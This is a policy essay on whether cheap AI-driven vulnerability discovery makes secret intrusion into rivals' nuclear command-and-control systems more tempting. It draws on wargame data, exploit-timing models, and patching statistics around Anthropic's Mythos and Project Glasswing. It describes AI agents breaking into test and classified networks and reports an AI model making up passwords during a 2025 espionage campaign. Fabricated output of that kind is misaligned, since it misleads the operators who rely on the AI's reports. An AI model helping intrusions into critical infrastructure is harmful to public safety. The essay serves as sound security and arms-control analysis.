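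The last barrier is that an attacker cannot rehearse on the real system. Anthropic could run its model a thousand times on OpenBSD and discard the failures, and AISI could reset its network after each run, but a failed attempt in a rival's NC3 might set off an alarm and end the pledge.

An example with an invented detection rate shows how much reliability helps an intruder who must stay hidden. Suppose defenders notice 30% of failed attempts, and the intruder keeps trying until it either gets in or sets off an alarm. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview's did on The Last Ones in April, the intruder gets in before setting off an alarm about 59% of the time. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, this rises to 97%. For such an intruder, the rise from 3 successes in 10 to 12 in 12 on a harder network therefore matters more than the low price. The example leaves out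 the chance that defenders notice a successful intrusion later, which could be large if the intruder stays for years.

A state could practise on a replica of its rival's system, as the developers of Stuxnet reportedly did with Iranian-style centrifuges. But building a faithful replica of NC3 would require much of the intelligence that the intrusion was supposed to provide.

### The ways in

The evidence about AI applies most directly to the commercial products in NC3. In 2008 the Royal Navy finished installing a command system based on Microsoft Windows in its submarines, including the Vanguard class, which carries Britain's nuclear missiles. The system handles sonar and conventional weapons, and a flaw in it would not let anyone launch a nuclear missile, but it shows that ordinary software can end up very close to nuclear weapons. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and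 exploited zero-days in every major operating system. A military copy of an operating system has the same flaws as a civilian one until someone fixes them or removes the faulty part.

Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian operators had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, which about 18,000 customers then installed. The affected organisations included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. The US Department of Energy said that the malware had reached only business networks, so the separation between the agency's office networks and its weapons work seems to have held.

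Each connection that engineers use to maintain and update NC3 equipment is also a possible way in. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, gave two examples in a 2017 *New York Times* article, *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*. In 2010, a badly installed circuit card caused crews in Wyoming to lose contact with 50 nuclear missiles for nearly an hour. The inquiry found that hackers might have been able to use internet connections to the silos to shut down the missiles' guidance systems. In the mid-1990s, Blair wrote, the Pentagon discovered that outsiders could have taken control of a radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines.

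Blair relied partly on interviews with officials, and the weaknesses described are now old. In response to the second weakness, the Navy changed its procedures so that a submarine crew would not accept an unexpected launch order without confirming it through another source. An AI agent that took over a transmitter today would still have to deceive the crew, and the tests on company networks don't measure whether it could. Blocking a genuine order might be easier than forging one, but the attacker would have to block it on every route.

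Modernization replaces old weaknesses with new ones. The United States has retired the floppy disks, is rebuilding much of its NC3 with digital components, and plans to link it more closely to conventional command networks. James Gosler, who spent years at Sandia National Laboratories looking for weaknesses in nuclear weapon components, saw a similar change earlier, when small programmable chips began to replace electromechanical parts. He remarked that systems built on such chips could no longer be called free of vulnerabilities. An engineer can check every state of a mechanical switch, but even a modest program has far too many states to check.

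In tests from 2012 to 2017, the US military found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all its weapon systems under development, according to *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In one case, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. The report does not name the systems, so its findings cannot be attributed to NC3, but they suggest that military software is not much more secure than commercial software. They also suggest that skilled people could exploit some of these vulnerabilities long before AI could.

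Owners of new equipment can use AI before attackers do, because they have the source code, which an attacker lacks, and can search it for vulnerabilities before the system enters service. Carlini and colleagues expect this advantage to favour defenders in the long run, after a difficult transition. A government in the middle of a decades-long replacement programme would have some systems that it had searched with AI alongside older ones that it could hardly change.

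The final opening is shared communications. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its operators disabled tens of thousands of modems on a commercial satellite network that the Ukrainian military used, without touching the satellite itself. The damage spread to users elsewhere in Europe, including the remote-control links of thousands of German wind turbines. A nuclear message sent over a shared link also depends on ground equipment that its military users may not own or inspect. Because of entanglement, an intruder seeking conventional military traffic could enter part of a rival's NC3 without knowing it.

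Most of these openings are at the edge of NC3, in its suppliers, maintenance connections and shared links, where the targets also look most like the networks on which AI has succeeded. A pledge that protected only "core" NC3 would leave out many of these openings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's version extends to known suppliers, so it would forbid more of what AI can already do. The parties would also have many more systems in which to find an intruder.

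### Weaknesses in cryptography

A spy who can decipher a rival's messages in transit has less need to break into the network. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they did not name an algorithm or a military system.

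Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the advice to papers in which Anthropic had slightly weakened the mathematical case for two of the post-quantum standards. But the companies said in the joint statement that the weaknesses they had reported were unrelated to those papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards.

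The NSA's announcement applies to operators of NC3 because national security systems are a legal category that includes military command and control. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, and the agency wants operators to identify equipment that they cannot update. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reports the agency's warnings that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The second warning is especially relevant to NC3 equipment, which can stay in service for decades.

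But the announcement does not show that anyone can read a nuclear order, let alone forge one. The move to post-quantum standards mainly concerns public-key cryptography, which lets two parties set up a secure connection without already sharing a secret. Military links may not need public-key cryptography, because the two ends can share secret keys in advance. How much NC3 relies on it is secret. Even if someone could decipher a link to a submarine, a forged order would still have to pass the crew's code check. The weaknesses are more likely to matter in supporting systems built on commercial technology, such as those that handle logistics or check that software updates are genuine.

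AI could also let a state learn more without breaking a pledge. Even the stricter pledge allows a state to intercept signals, so deciphering them would not break it. If AI made deciphering easier, a state might have less to gain from a forbidden intrusion, though this would do little to reassure its rival.

### What only classified tests could settle

The public evidence supports less confidence as the target gets closer to the core of NC3. AI can certainly find and exploit flaws in commercial software, which exposes suppliers and military offices that use the same products. It can also take over a well-designed network that it is already connected to, at least when nobody is actively defending it. These results reasonably suggest that AI could help a skilled team reach systems at the edge of NC3. Outsiders cannot estimate with any confidence whether it could get into an isolated warning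 or launch network and stay there unnoticed.

A government could learn more by attacking a copy of its own NC3. It would need to start the AI agent outside the isolated part, use the real software and old hardware, and have the usual defenders on duty without telling them when the attack would start. The most useful measurements would be how often the agent crossed into the isolated network and how often the defenders caught it before it finished. The NSA reportedly already uses Mythos, and some government may have run such a test, though it would have strong reasons to hide the result.

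Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only the government's own defences. A state would need an accurate copy of its rival's NC3 to know whether its agents could get in, or it would have to try breaking into the real system, which a no-access pledge would forbid. Governments will probably have to decide whether to keep such a pledge while knowing much more about how well an AI intruder would do against their own systems than against the rival's. A government that found its own network easy to enter might assume that its rival knew this too.

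## Does cheaper discovery make secret access more tempting?

Cheaper discovery probably makes secret access to a rival's NC3 more tempting, but by less than the fall in price suggests, because finding a flaw was never most of the cost of such access. AI may increase the temptation more by making leaders more confident that an attack would work.

The head of the NSA reportedly said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026). A US official explained that this was a red-team test, meaning an authorised attack, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026). Classified systems include many besides NC3, so the test is weak evidence that Mythos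 could reach a warning computer. But an American official who heard the result might well suspect that the rival's systems are just as weak, and that the rival suspects American systems are weak too.

The argument against relying on a pledge is that both governments build secret access whatever they have promised. AI makes it easier to find a way into NC3, and access would be valuable because it could limit the damage in a war or reveal what the rival intends. Each government also expects the other to seek it.

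### The price of getting in

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) says that Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, while a single zero-day sold on the grey market for hundreds of thousands. At that price, several zero-days would have made up roughly 1% of the programme's cost, so getting them free from an AI would have saved little. Most of the money presumably went on learning how the Iranian plant worked and on building and testing malware that could damage it.

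The comparison slightly understates how much AI could help. Stuxnet's zero-days were in Windows, which anyone can buy and study, whereas there is no market for flaws in early-warning computers. AI can also do some of the later work, as it did when it moved through whole test networks. But some of the work is physical. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) describes nuclear command centres as reachable only by tapping fibre-optic cables on the rival's own soil or by intercepting encrypted radio and satellite signals within line of sight. To plant a flaw in many weapons at once, a state would have to infiltrate the supply chain for their components, which takes years of planning.

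AI-enabled vulnerability discovery helps most when a government already has a way to reach the target, such as a tapped cable, an agent inside a supplier or an antenna in the right place. That government may have lacked only a flaw to exploit, and AI could remove this last obstacle. A government without such access gains much less, because an AI model can't tap a cable. This is a problem for a pledge because the states with the most capable intelligence services, which would probably gain the most, are also the ones whose promises would matter most.

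### What access would be worth

Some invented numbers help to separate two uses of access. Suppose two nuclear-armed states dispute a territory worth 10 to each, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. One state has secret access that, if it works, would cut the rival's launch links and reduce that state's loss to 5.

If war is coming anyway, even mediocre access is useful. Access with a 50% chance of working lowers the expected loss from 100 to 52.5. But it must be much more reliable to justify choosing war. A leader can always give up the territory and lose 10, so war makes sense only if its expected loss is below 10. At 90% reliability, the expected loss is 14.5 and the leader should give way. The expected losses from fighting and giving way are equal when reliability is just under 95%.

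States can still be tempted to build access that might fail, even though it is a poor basis for war, because military planners prepare for wars that their governments hope to avoid. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the stronger side in an unequal pair, such as the United States and North Korea, to find such access especially attractive, because the weaker side's small arsenal leaves fewer weapons to stop. Spies can tolerate even less reliable access, since a foothold that fails to produce intelligence does little harm unless the defenders find it.

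Secret access to a rival's NC3 would probably not be worth much on its own. A state whose NC3 is disabled will eventually recover it, and will then hurry to restore its forces because it believes an attack is imminent. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore doubt that anyone would seriously plan to disable a rival's NC3 without also planning to destroy its weapons. They cite CANOPY WING, an alleged American Cold War programme known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. It reportedly included jamming Soviet communications just before an attack, so that Moscow could not order a counterattack, and using computer-simulated voices to give false commands to aircraft and submarines. The details are sketchy and come from a hostile intelligence service, but if they are roughly right, planners wanted this kind of access decades before AI could help them get it.

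The danger of exposure is a reason not to build access, even as insurance. Suppose the chance of war in a given year is 1%. The access described above, with its 50% chance of working, then saves 0.475 a year on average. Suppose also that the rival has a 10% chance of discovering the access that year, and that discovery would raise the chance of war by five percentage points. That adds an expected loss of 0.5, slightly more than the access saves. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a small change in any of them would reverse the result. A government that thinks its hackers are undetectable will put the chance of discovery close to zero and build the access.

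### Why each side expects the other to try

International relations scholars call the underlying problem the security dilemma. A state takes steps to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a war. In Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a podcast interview about the 2026 article, Schneider says states may misread each other in this way because they cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones or because the technology favours the attacker.

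In cyber operations against NC3, a foothold for spying looks the same as one for sabotage. Gartzke and Lindsay suggest that war planners who understood a rival's NC3 better might show more restraint in attacking it, but the rival could mistake the necessary reconnaissance for an attempted attack. It is less certain that technology now favours the attacker, but after a year of published reports of AI break-ins, a prudent official would at least plan for that possibility.

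News reports have probably strengthened these suspicions. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model, which could help the NSA break into networks in China or Iran. Сизов (2026) notes in *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, a Ukrainian summary of the same story, that the newspaper relied on anonymous sources and that it was unclear whether the agency was using the model or the engineers in active hacking operations. Neither account mentions nuclear targets, but a Chinese official could not know whether nuclear networks were included and might think it reckless to assume they were not.

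Fear of American intrusion does not by itself give China a good reason to break into American NC3, because doing so would not keep the United States out of China's networks. The natural response is better defence, and money spent on matching American access could not be spent on defence. Matching would make more sense if it deterred the United States from using its access, as missiles deter the use of missiles, but secret access is poorly suited to deterrence.

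### An advantage that cannot be shown

Nuclear weapons deter because a state can display them. The Soviet Union drove missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and let satellites photograph its bases. This revealed little that an enemy could use, since knowing about a missile doesn't help much in stopping it, and one that gets through can destroy a capital.

To convince a rival that the launch links in its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system are compromised, a state would have to reveal details that would tell the rival's engineers what to repair. A vague warning would convince nobody, because a state with no access could issue the same one. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, and argue that it makes cyber operations far more useful for winning a war than for deterring one.

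The harm comes from the two sides' different expectations about a war. In the invented crisis, the rival thinks each state would lose 100 in a war. It expects its opponent to give up a territory worth 10 rather than fight, so it stands firm. The opponent expects to lose only 5 because of its secret access, so it stands firm too. If the rival knew about the access, it would probably back down. But if its opponent told it, the rival would repair the links, and the opponent's expected loss would return to 100. Both governments can reason soundly and still end up at war, because they disagree about who would prevail and the one that is right can't reveal why without losing its advantage.

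Gartzke and Lindsay examine how a nuclear standoff could unfold, depending on whether an intrusion has succeeded and whether the target has noticed it and repaired the system.

| | NC3 intact | NC3 compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Target notices nothing | Deterrence holds | High risk of war |
| Target finds a problem it can't fix | Rival can bluff, or target may fire before it loses its weapons | Rival can coerce, or target may fire before it loses its weapons |
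| Target finds a problem and fixes it | Hostility spirals | Hostility spirals |

A target can find a problem even when its NC3 is intact, because some alarms are false. Most writers on the subject worry about the middle row, where a frightened government uses its weapons while it still can. Gartzke and Lindsay consider the top right cell more dangerous, where the target doesn't know its NC3 is damaged. A government that does know has at least learned that it is weaker than it thought, and may compromise. They deduce this from bargaining theory, without evidence from actual cases, and describe the added risk of nuclear war as small.

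They also allow for exceptions. An attacker with several ways in, or with hidden components that take weeks to remove, could reveal some access and still have a usable threat for a short time. AI might make this more common by helping a state find so many flaws that it could disclose one and still have others to use. But a concession won this way might not last, because the rival could go back on the deal once it had repaired the damage.

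They are pessimistic about a pledge. Monitoring and enforcement would be difficult for a technology that depends on deception, and the United States would have strong reasons to keep preparing access in case deterrence failed, even if it benefited from a ban. They wrote this before AI could find flaws cheaply, so the temptation they describe does not depend on AI.

### What 580 players did

The best evidence on how people might behave with such access comes from a wargame reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). In it, 580 people played in 115 groups, mostly of four to six, and each group acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear-armed state. The paper's list of sessions runs from May 2018 to May 2020 and includes military colleges, universities and Sandia National Laboratories.

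The cabinets faced a neighbour of equal strength. In a mild crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and took control of the region. In a severe crisis, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. The organisers randomly gave each team an exploit against the neighbour's NC3, a vulnerability in its own NC3, both or neither.

The organisers described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical terms. In both cases, an attack had a high probability of success and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unpredictable period. Teams with an exploit were told that it might not last, and teams with a vulnerability were told that there was no clear way to fix it.

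| Team had | Used exploit, mild crisis | Used exploit, severe crisis | Nuclear alert, mild crisis | Nuclear use, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45% | 82% | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | About half that rate | 92% | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | Had none | Had none | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | Had none | Had none | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the mild crisis. In the severe crisis, 81% of teams put their nuclear forces on alert. The rate was almost 90% among teams with an exploit and lowest among teams with only a vulnerability.

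Teams with only a vulnerability were among the safest, though they should have been the most dangerous if fear of losing control drove leaders to strike first. About 60% of players on those teams in the mild crisis, and 48% in the severe crisis, said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work if they tried to use them. The finding weakens one of the main reasons for wanting a pledge, the fear that a state might launch in panic if it discovers an intruder. It also weakens a reason for staying out of a rival's NC3.

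Schneider and colleagues conclude that confidence in an exploit was more dangerous than fear of a vulnerability. In their written plans for the severe crisis, 43 teams described attacks meant to stop the neighbour from using its nuclear weapons. Twenty relied on the cyber exploit, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four left it out. Players treated the exploit as more dependable than its description justified. Many also thought a cyberattack was less provocative than an air strike because it was covert. Some teams with a vulnerability planned to fix it, although they had no clear way to do so.

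About nine of the 97 teams in the severe crisis used nuclear weapons, and all of them had an exploit. Only about half the teams had one, so if exploits made no difference, the chance that all nine would have one is about 1 in 500. The gap between 21% and 11% is much less reliable because it depends on a few teams.

Fear led some vulnerable teams to plan to hand launch authority to lower-ranking commanders in advance (pre-delegation) or to automate the launch. Schneider and colleagues give examples but don't report how often this happened. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell the neighbour about the order. Such orders make it harder to disarm a state by cutting its communications, but they also mean that a cyber intrusion could start a nuclear war without a decision by the head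 of state.

The results are discouraging for a pledge that depends on reciprocity. In the mild crisis, teams that were themselves vulnerable used their exploit about half as often as teams that weren't. In the severe crisis this restraint disappeared. One team wrote, "We must assume our NC3 system is compromised", and planned to attack the neighbour's NC3 to buy time. The repeated-game model predicts the same pattern.

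### What a game can show about governments

The game is good evidence that people find this kind of weapon attractive once they have it. The players included officials, military officers and technical nuclear experts as well as students, and the experts used the exploit too. Random assignment makes it likely that the exploit caused the difference between teams.

The game is weaker evidence about whether a government would break a pledge. The players had made no promise, and they didn't have to decide whether to spend years building access in peacetime, because the organisers gave them that access. They had one move in each crisis and no live opponent to punish overconfidence. The exploit was also deliberately extreme. Schneider and colleagues note that a single exploit could do so much only against a highly centralised NC3 with very little backup.

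Players may also have used the exploit because they felt the organisers wanted them to. But in the severe crisis, just over 30% of the teams with no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway, which counts against this explanation. Even those teams, however, had received a card saying that they had no access to the neighbour's NC3, which could have given them the idea.

A real cabinet would have lawyers, intelligence officers who knew how the exploit might fail, and much more to lose. It would also be more tired and frightened than people playing a three-hour game. The game can't show which of these differences matters more. Schneider and colleagues cautiously conclude that a norm against attacking NC3 may be difficult to reach, because states will value an effective exploit and can't verify that their rivals are holding back.

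### Would AI make leaders more confident?

The game took place before language models could break into networks, so any link between its results and AI is an inference, though a plausible one. An adviser who once could say only that an attack would probably work might now report that an AI agent had taken over a hardened test network in 12 out of 12 attempts. That could seem certain enough to a leader in the invented crisis, who needs to be about 95% sure.

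Testers would need more than 50 successes in a row to be reasonably sure that the true success rate was above 95%. Even then, the result might not hold on the target network, because they would have measured it on a different one.

AI could also encourage overconfidence. Schneider says in the podcast that current AI products are built to make users feel confident in their output, and that attacks that deceive or manipulate could then create misplaced certainty. This is a hypothesis, which she raises as a subject for her next paper. Claude made up passwords during the 2025 espionage campaign, which gives the hypothesis some support. A cabinet in a crisis might not have time to check the output, as the operators in that campaign did.

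AI could also make secret access less tempting. The players were told only that there was a "high probability of success". Repeated AI tests would give a government a measured failure rate, and a leader who would have accepted the vaguer phrase might hold back on seeing a figure of 70%. Defenders have AI too, and an attacker who thinks they may soon find and fix the flaw has less reason to rely on it in a war. Schneider and colleagues likewise expect investment in defence to produce restraint by making attackers less confident.

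The leader's confidence will therefore depend a good deal on who gives the briefing. Technical staff who have watched an agent fail will probably be more cautious than officials who have seen only the main result. Gartzke and Lindsay recommend that the president and the secretary of defence personally understand and authorise any operation against NC3, although they admit that the technical details make this hard.

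### Where the temptation is greatest

Leaders can be more certain about some networks than others. Schneider's 2026 article uses network theory to explain why, treating a system as points, called nodes, joined by links. A network with many small nodes and many routes between them, like the internet, can lose many nodes and keep working. A network that depends on a few large hubs can fail after losing two or three of them. Hub-based networks are also cheaper to run and easier to control, so governments like them for nuclear orders.

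When a network depends on a few hubs, an attacker can be fairly sure what destroying them would do. Schneider therefore expects centralised nuclear networks to tempt attackers most to strike first, especially if the networks are separate from conventional ones, because the attacker then knows exactly what it is hitting. If the hubs are entangled with conventional forces, she expects the main risk to be that a conventional attack is misread. Many small nodes shared with conventional forces make accidents more likely. Small, separate nodes with many links are the safest but most expensive arrangement.

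Real systems mix these types. Modern warning networks have so many sensors that disabling one achieves little, but their data flow to a few processing centres, which are much better targets. Command centres are the most dangerous to lose and the hardest to reach. Diverse weapons protect a state because an attacker needs a separate exploit, and separate access, for each type. AI could make the exploits easier to find, since many copies of a model can search many systems at once, but the attacker would still have to get into each system.

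Schneider worries most about attacks that falsify data so that officers stop trusting what they see. As a young lieutenant in South Korea, she watched a screen for signs of a North Korean attack, and a more experienced colleague could tell her which sensor tended to malfunction at that hour, so she could ignore it and believe the others. She says in the podcast that with today's many sensors and algorithms, she would have to believe everything or nothing. An officer in that position might dismiss a real attack or report a false one. Schneider thinks these attacks are more likely to succeed than attempts to shut down a command centre, and more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use.

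Her predictions come mainly from theory, and the secrecy of real NC3 makes them hard to test. They do suggest that a government can act without waiting for a rival's promise. Even if it trusts only a few people to give nuclear orders, it can send those orders by several very different routes, as the United States already does with its submarines. In the hypothetical crisis, if one more route lowered the attacker's confidence of success from 95% to 90%, giving way would become the better choice.

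## Do flaws found by AI last long enough to be worth keeping secret?

Flaws that AI finds in commercial software probably won't stay secret for as long as zero-days used to, because other people can find them with similar tools. But so far repairs lag far behind discoveries, and an exploit against NC3, where updates are probably slow, could last for years. An exploit's lifespan affects how much a state gives up by promising not to use it, and how soon a state without such a promise would want to use it.

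### When to use a stored exploit

A government that uses an exploit may reveal it, but if the government waits, someone else may find and fix the flaw first. Axelrod and Iliev modelled this choice in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014).

Each year the government could gain s, the stakes, by using the exploit. It knows this year's stakes but only the odds of future ones. It therefore picks a threshold T and uses the exploit whenever s is at least T, which gives it an average gain of G(T). Persistence, P, is the chance that the exploit will still work next year if the government doesn't use it this year. Stealth, S, is the same chance if it does. The weight w on next year's gains corresponds to δ in the model of the pledge.

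If the stakes reach the threshold, the government gains G(T) on average and keeps a working exploit with probability S. If they don't, it gains nothing and keeps the exploit with probability P. The exploit's value V is therefore

V = Pr(s≥T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s≥T)]wPV

and collecting the V terms gives

V = Pr(s≥T)G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s≥T)w(P − S)].

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, with w = 0.9 and S = 0.1. With a threshold of 4, the government acts half the time and gains 5 on average when it does. If P is 0.95, V is 2.5 / 0.5275, or 4.74. The table gives V at every threshold for this exploit and for a less persistent one.

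| Threshold T | V if P = 0.95 | V if P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 4.26 | **3.92** |
| 3 | 4.58 | 3.80 |
| 4 | **4.74** | 3.42 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 2.74 |
| 6 | 3.67 | 1.64 |

When persistence falls to 0.5, the best threshold for using the exploit drops from 4 to 2, and the exploit loses 17% of its value. The government would then use it in all but the most trivial disputes, because it probably won't have the exploit much longer.

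Axelrod and Iliev conclude that more searching for flaws makes each exploit shorter-lived, cheaper and likely to be used sooner. This partly helps restraint pledges, because a state gives up less by making one. But a state that has made no pledge, or means to break one, has more reason to use an exploit in a minor crisis.

Stealth has the opposite effect on timing. If P is 0.8, raising S from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1 and almost triples the exploit's value. A spy who expects to go unnoticed should therefore start at once, while a saboteur whose work will be obvious should wait for something important. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) found that a typical zero-day attack lasted 312 days, which implies an S of about 0.3 over a year if the risk of exposure is constant.

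### Exploits saved for a war

Access to a rival's NC3 might be worth little in most years and a great deal in a war, so the roll of a die is a poor model of nuclear stakes. Axelrod and Iliev also consider stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which give rare events more weight. With these stakes and the same w and S, the fall in persistence from 0.95 to 0.5 cuts the exploit's value by 36%, from 20.0 to 12.8.

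The effect is larger still if the exploit is useful only in war. In the earlier example, access is worth 200 in a war that has a 1% chance of starting each year. The same fall in persistence cuts the exploit's value from 13.1 to 3.6, because it will probably stop working long before any war. An exploit has a 60% chance of lasting ten years at 95% annual persistence, compared with about 0.1% at 50%.

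An operation that needs several exploits is more fragile than one that needs a single exploit. Stuxnet used four zero-days. If an operation needs four exploits and each independently has a 95% chance of lasting the year, there is an 81% chance that all four will last. If each has a 50% chance, the chance that all four will last is 6%.

Paulson and Griffin argue in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* that the model defines the stakes too loosely and that leaders in a tense political climate tend to regard every situation as high-stakes. They also point out that future stakes depend on present ones, and that the model leaves out the losses after a victim discovers an operation, such as the damage to relations between the United States and Germany after the alleged bugging of Angela Merkel's phone.

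The last objection is especially important for NC3, where discovery could worsen a nuclear crisis. If the government loses 2 whenever its use of the exploit leads to exposure, the best threshold in the die example rises from 4 to 5 for the persistent exploit and from 2 to 3 for the short-lived one. A large enough loss would make any use a mistake. In the simplest version of Paulson and Griffin's model, a government should use a cyber weapon either immediately or never.

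### How long zero-days used to last

Before AI, zero-days could last for years. In one collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, the average life after discovery was 6.9 years. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the stock. Exploits could also stop working for other reasons, such as a programmer rewriting the faulty code without noticing the flaw.

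An average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly persistence of about 0.87 if the risk is constant. If rediscovery were the only risk, yearly persistence would be 0.94. The more persistent exploit in the worked example is therefore slightly more persistent than the historical average.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more rediscovery in a different dataset. They examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and counted how often at least two independent parties reported the same one. The rate was 12.7% overall and ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android operating system. One of their examples is Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, which went unnoticed for about three years before two teams found it within days of each other.

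These rates don't directly measure how long a secret exploit will last. They come from flaws that people reported, and intelligence agencies may look for different flaws with different methods. On the other hand, a reported flaw soon gets fixed, which leaves less time for anyone else to find it. Herr and colleagues mention one small sample from a real government stockpile, the NSA hacking tools leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers. One of the five serious vulnerabilities had already been found in use elsewhere and patched. Herr and colleagues advise scepticism about the resulting 20% figure, since outsiders don't know how large the stockpile was.

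### What AI has changed so far

AI should make rediscovery more common because it lets many people search the same code with similar methods. Suppose a model finds a particular flaw in one run in a thousand, which is roughly what happened with the old flaw in OpenBSD. Another team that makes a hundred runs has about a 10% chance of finding it too, and a team that makes a thousand has a 63% chance. If one government can easily find a flaw with AI, other governments probably can too. Flaws that take rare skill or inside knowledge to find should last longer.

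The direct evidence is suggestive but hard to interpret. Much of it comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos to find and fix flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to about 1,660 in early November, more than a fifth of the ledger. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, takes this as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the jump could partly reflect the timing of updates, and some duplicates may be flaws that its own models found twice.

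In a clearer case, a team called AISLE found an OpenSSL vulnerability and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it, according to VulnCheck. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the recent rise in vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 major software organisations.

Rediscovery doesn't end an exploit's life unless someone fixes the flaw. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic's dashboard listed 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to open-source projects and 97 patched (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number reported and still unpatched had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. About 30,000 more candidate flaws had not yet gone through outside review, and some will turn out to be false alarms.

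VulnCheck counts 217 fixes, fewer than the 629 above. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the counts differ because only 217 ledger entries have the status "fixed". The 629 also include patches that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic. Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix in their own products, so both understate the project's total effect. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found the low number of patches in May odd and complained that Anthropic released too little detail for outsiders to check its account.

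The main delay in fixing flaws is human work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and reports that some overloaded maintainers asked the company to slow down. Someone must first confirm that the flaw is real. Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) reports that reviewers in a GitHub and Microsoft pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 reports for six projects.

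Organisations fix flaws faster when they control their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. Checking findings carefully before reporting them also seems to help. Cornelißen's small AI search of open-source projects checks every finding first, and the projects' maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported.

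AI can also write the patches. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems searched open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. They found 54 flaws and patched 43 of them, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. The contest did not measure how long it takes busy volunteers to review a patch or millions of users to install it.

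A rough calculation shows why repair matters as much as discovery. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone else will find a government's secret flaw this year. If only 12% of such discoveries lead to a patch within the year, persistence is still 0.94. If 80% do, it falls to 0.60. These assume that the target installs every patch at once, and any delay would raise persistence again. (The 12% is also only a convenient figure here, since many of Anthropic's reports were recent in November and more patches will follow.)

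### Why NC3 may be an exception

Engineers who change software in an early-warning or launch network have to make sure the new version won't block a real order or create a false alarm. They may need to test it with old equipment and have the whole system recertified. There are no public figures on how long this takes, but it is probably much slower than updating commercial software, where users can tolerate an occasional fault.

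Industrial control systems are a rough stand-in for nuclear systems, since their operators also worry that an update could stop something important. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues found in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* that makers issued minor updates for industrial control systems every 178 days on average, compared with every 20 days for mobile phones. Owners may take longer to install them. Some products get no updates because the maker has stopped supporting them, and a flaw in one of these can last as long as the machine that runs it.

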